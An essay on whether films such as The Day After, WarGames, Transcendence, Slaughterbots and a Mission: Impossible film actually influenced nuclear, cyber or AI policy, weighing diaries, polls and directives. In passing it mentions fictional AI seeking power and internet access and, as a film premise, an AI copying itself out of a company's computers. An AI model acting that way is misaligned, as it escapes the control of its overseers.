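ABC broadcast *The Day After* on November 20, 1983. For about the first half of the film, people in and around Kansas City plan a wedding, run a farm and work at a hospital, while news of a crisis over Berlin plays on radios and televisions in the background. Then missiles launch from silos near their homes, and Soviet missiles arrive soon afterwards. The survivors spend the rest of the film dying of burns, radiation and hunger.

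The makers of *The Day After* shot much of it in Lawrence, Kansas, and cast local people in about 65 of the 80 speaking parts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They wanted the victims to look like ordinary Americans from the middle of the country. One student quoted in KU History's *ABC's made-for-TV movie, The Day After, Filmed in Lawrence* thought the choice was shrewd because it would make people realise that "it won't be just New York and Chicago". About 100 million people watched the film, and ABC showed the last hour without commercials.

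In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for October 10, President Reagan wrote that he had watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David that morning, and that the film was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". Later writers have drawn large conclusions from those four words. Lowry's CNN article, *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, says the film "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War". Spinazze's *Immerse yourself in a movie that changed the world* (2018) says Reagan wrote that the film changed his mind about nuclear policy.

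The October entry contains no such statement. Reagan wrote that he couldn't tell whether the film would help the "anti nukes", and that his own reaction was that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy. On November 18, two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over" and present it as a reason to continue as before. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC immediately after the film.

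The November entry records a different change of mind. Reagan had come to think that the Soviet leaders were so afraid of an attack that somebody ought to tell them America had no such intention. The political scientist Beth Fischer dates a "Reagan reversal" to these months, followed by a much more conciliatory speech in January 1984. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* summarises her argument, in which *The Day After* is one of three causes. Another is Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow so much that Soviet forces went on alert. The exercise seems a better explanation of why Reagan started thinking about Soviet fears, since *The Day After* is about what a nuclear attack does to people in Kansas.

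Reagan also feared nuclear war well before he saw the film. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, quotes him saying in April 1982 that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Wittner describes this as a change of rhetoric when the peace movement was strong, so the statement may have been partly public relations. Reagan's March 1983 speech proposing a missile shield is stronger evidence, because he hoped to make nuclear weapons obsolete and few people around him had asked for it. Unredacted, a blog about declassified documents, calls him a nuclear abolitionist.

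People most often connect the film with the December 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for more than two and a half years. The film may have made Reagan's fear more vivid, but it is hard to find a decision he would have made differently without it.

The public's opinions about nuclear policy didn't change much either, according to *Before and After The Day After* (1986), for which William Adams and colleagues polled Americans shortly before and shortly after the broadcast. One probable reason is that Americans had been thinking about the subject for some time, and many already agreed with the film. About a million people had marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives had passed a resolution for a nuclear freeze in May 1983.

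### A climate film with a survey before it

The evidence is better for *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on a new ice age within days. The risk researcher Anthony Leiserowitz anticipated the film's release and obtained a grant to study it. According to the grant description on Grantome, a database of research grants, the film was expected to make Americans more worried about climate change and more likely to think it would be sudden.

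Leiserowitz surveyed the country in the week before the film's release and again about a month later. He found that 83% of people who had seen it were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. People who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film, so its effect could be smaller than the 11-point gap.

But national opinion did not change. Only about one adult in ten saw the film in a cinema, so even if it caused the entire 11-point gap, it would have raised concern among all adults by 0.1 × 11, or 1.1 percentage points, which a survey of ordinary size can't detect. American climate policy didn't change either. George W. Bush, who had rejected the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, won re-election that November.

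*Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster* credits the film with changing "voting patterns", but Leiserowitz measured how people said they intended to vote. The clearest national effect was on news coverage. By his count, American media gave the film more than ten times the coverage they had given the 2001 report of the UN's climate panel.

In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) surveyed British filmgoers and found them more anxious about climate change after the film, but less convinced that it would cause extreme events. They had trouble telling the film's science from its invention, and some apparently discounted both. German cinemagoers also thought climate change less probable after the film, but were more willing to ask politicians to act. This fits the German survey of AI predictions by Brauner and colleagues, in which how bad people thought a development would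 be was barely related to how likely they thought it was.

Many of the British viewers also said they wanted to act on climate change but didn't know how. Viewers of a film about AI would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse.

### The president's question about *WarGames*

*WarGames* has the best claim to have changed a policy. In the film, a bored teenager in Seattle, looking for unreleased computer games, dials into a military computer that now controls the launch of America's nuclear missiles. He begins what he thinks is a game, and the computer nearly starts a real nuclear war.

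Lawrence Lasker, one of the writers of *WarGames*, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. He called Nancy Reagan's office and arranged a screening at Camp David, as he recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*. The president watched the film on June 4, 1983, the day after its release. On June 8 he interrupted a White House meeting to describe the plot at length, and asked General John Vessey, the head of the armed forces, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think".

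Fifteen months after the screening, on September 17, 1984, Reagan signed the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, known as NSDD-145. It warned that government computers were highly vulnerable to "unauthorized electronic access" and set up a committee to write security rules. It also gave the job of overseeing them to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing Washington.

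It is less clear that *WarGames* changed anyone's mind. Experts had been giving the same warning for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, told the government in 1967 that networked computers would be insecure, according to MIT Technology Review (2016). He later advised Lasker and his partner, who wrote the film. When they asked whether a teenager could get into a military system, Ware told them that officers sometimes left a connection open so they could work from home at the weekend. The warning the president heard from the film was one Ware had given the government 16 years earlier.

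Vessey passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defence and former NSA analyst, whom Kaplan (2016) identifies as the directive's main author. Latham didn't need convincing either. He had long known about the danger and had a solution, which the president now wanted to hear. The solution also suited Latham, since the directive made the holder of his job chairman of the new committee.

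Some of this work might have happened without the film. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an earlier version of the directive, survives with a CIA official's cover note dated September 7, 1983. The official describes a group of staff from several agencies who had first met on August 29, about twelve weeks after the screening, to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telephone and radio traffic. The White House had also recently issued another telecommunications policy, so officials were already revising rules in this area. But the CIA official says that adding computers significantly changed the scope of the old policy, and Reagan had asked about computers. The film could have caused the whole revision, or it could have sped up the revision and widened it a little. The dates are consistent with both.

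Congressional committees considering the first federal laws against hacking also watched clips from the film. That summer the FBI had traced a group of real teenagers in Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The clips and the arrests were more persuasive together. Representative Jack Brooks, who didn't want a spy agency supervising civilian computers, later won passage of a law that overrode much of NSDD-145, which the film had helped to produce.

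For people hoping to warn about AI, the most instructive fact about *WarGames* is that the government ignored one of its two warnings. The film begins with officers who hesitate to launch their missiles in a drill, so their superiors conclude that people are unreliable and hand the job to a machine. The commander of the real base told the writers he liked this theme because the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people out of the process to save time. Yet the published directive covers how to keep intruders out of computers and doesn't address what the computers should be allowed to decide. When a film contains two warnings, viewers may act on the one that already has an office and a budget devoted to it.

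David Kirby, who studies scientists who advise filmmakers, calls this use of films the "WarGames effect". He compares it to the Ghost of Christmas Future in *A Christmas Carol*, who shows Scrooge a terrible future he can still prevent. Kirby says the scientists who advised on the 1998 asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor". AI researchers want something very similar after *The Terminator*.

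### Films as occasions

*Transcendence* (2014) is a bad film by most accounts, but it still helped people who worried about AI. A dying computer scientist, played by Johnny Depp, has his mind copied into a computer. Moments after waking, the copy asks for more power and an internet connection, and his grieving wife agrees. Within a few years it can rebuild solar panels and human bodies out of microscopic machines. Vice's *The Pop Singularity of 'Transcendence'* reported that critics were "eviscerating" the film, and called the virus that defeats the machine a folly, because such an intelligence would already have rewritten its own code. The film cost roughly $100 million and took in about $23 million in the United States.

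On the opening weekend of *Transcendence*, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell published an essay in the *Huffington Post* that began with the film. A version appeared in the *Independent* about two weeks later. They argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, perhaps the worst in history. If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, we would not just tell it to call when it got here, yet that is more or less how we were treating AI. The film's release gave them an occasion to publish, but their argument didn't draw on its plot. Hawking's fame brought the essay attention, and newspapers around the world reported that he was worried.

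Tegmark helped to found the Future of Life Institute that same spring, and his three co-authors joined its advisory board. In 2017 Russell and the institute made *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes. It opens like a phone launch, with a confident executive on a stage. He throws a palm-sized drone into the air, and it finds a dummy by recognising its face and fires a small explosive charge into its forehead. The audience applauds. News reports then show swarms of the drones killing politicians and students, and nobody can tell who sent them. At the end Russell tells viewers that there is still time to prevent this.

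Campaigners showed the film in Geneva in November 2017, during the first formal UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Governments had been holding informal talks on the subject since 2014 and had agreed in December 2016 to set up the expert group. The LessWrong proposal says that the film led to debates and "subsequent regulations", but the debates began before the film, and the eleven guiding principles that governments in the group agreed on in 2019 aren't binding. A treaty needed the agreement of countries that were developing such weapons, and their own experts didn't need the film to understand what drones could do.

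Millions of people watched *Slaughterbots* online, and it gave reporters something to show and opponents something to criticise. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, objected that governments would develop defences against small drones, and that even simple nets would stop many of them. Russell and his colleagues published a reply. The debate was probably better for the campaign than no discussion at all, but it kept people talking about one scenario instead of the treaty.

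### How a joke became a cause

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report published that day, mentioned that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one evening at Camp David. In the film's first few minutes, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, said that if the president hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

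Reed's sentence implies that Biden was already concerned, and the rest of the report shows that he was. His cabinet had discussed AI at two meetings, and so had his science advisers. In June, before the film opened in July, he had told campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. Reed said the president had been alarmed by voice cloning and by fake pictures of himself and his dog. The order addressed such fakes by calling for labels on AI-generated material, and it required leading developers to share safety test results with the government.

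Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order, citing only Reed's remark, which seems at least half joking. The claim went beyond its evidence within two days, whereas *The Day After* took decades to acquire its reputation for changing Reagan's mind. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Pacing, setting and realism in the six films

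The LessWrong proposal recommends a very slow build-up, with the world ending in the last few minutes. None of these films is structured that way. In *The Day After*, the proposal's main precedent, Kansas City is destroyed halfway through, and the rest of the film shows the consequences.

| Film | When the danger strikes | Setting | Effect with the best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Day After* | Halfway | A real Kansas town, in the present | Attention, and an occasion for both sides |
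| *The Day After Tomorrow* | Early, then worse within days | Real cities, impossible weather | More concern among viewers |
| *WarGames* | Nearly, at the end | A Seattle suburb, in the present | Attention from a president |
| *Transcendence* | Moments after the machine wakes | Laboratories and a desert town | An occasion |
| *Slaughterbots* | Within minutes | A product launch, slightly in the future | An occasion |
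| *Mission: Impossible* | In the opening minutes | A world of spies | Perhaps a little attention |

Six films are too few to establish a pattern, but *WarGames* suggests one way realism could matter. Reagan asked a factual question, and because the writers had checked with Ware, an expert could answer yes within a week. A president who asked the same thing after *The Day After Tomorrow* would have learned that ice ages don't arrive in days, and might have stopped listening. Today's experts would disagree if asked about a film in which AI kills everyone. They might give a clearer answer about a film with a smaller and more certain event, such as an AI system copying itself out of a company's computers, and a government might do more in response.

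A film seems to need hardly any realism to give advocates an occasion to make their case. *Transcendence* did this despite being slow, silly and unpopular. Advocates who want only such an occasion can prepare an essay and wait for the next film about AI instead of funding one themselves.

### The films nobody mentions

All six films are on this list because somebody has credited them with an effect or used them to get attention. Ronald Reagan is usually said to have been moved by two films, but he and his wife showed films at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights for eight years, and would have seen hundreds. If he watched 300, and each had a 1% chance that the government would soon adopt some policy on its subject for unrelated reasons, then on average three would look influential without having influenced anything.

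Mark Weinberg, a press aide who attended many of Reagan's film evenings, says it is "just not true" that films shaped Reagan's policy on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons, and that Reagan watched them for entertainment. Weinberg was defending his former boss against that claim, and he also says that *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's commitment to getting rid of nuclear weapons. But unlike almost everyone else who has written about the subject, he saw how Reagan behaved after films that had no effect on policy.

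Films that are not credited with changing policy are easy to find. In 1983 alone, Americans could also see *Special Bulletin*, a television film about nuclear terrorism in South Carolina, and *Testament*, about a Californian town dying slowly of fallout. Critics admired both, but nobody credits either with changing policy. The same is true of nearly all of the 142 influential AI films that Cave, Dihal and colleagues selected from a century of cinema.

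Scientists helped make *Contagion* (2011) accurate, and one of them, the virologist Ian Lipkin, worked on it to warn people about the danger of a pandemic. The film was a hit, but most governments were still unprepared for Covid nine years later. However, in 2021 Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary, said the scramble for vaccines at the end of the film was one reason he had insisted on ordering so many doses early. The vaccines were by then the most popular thing his government had done, so he may have exaggerated the film's influence.
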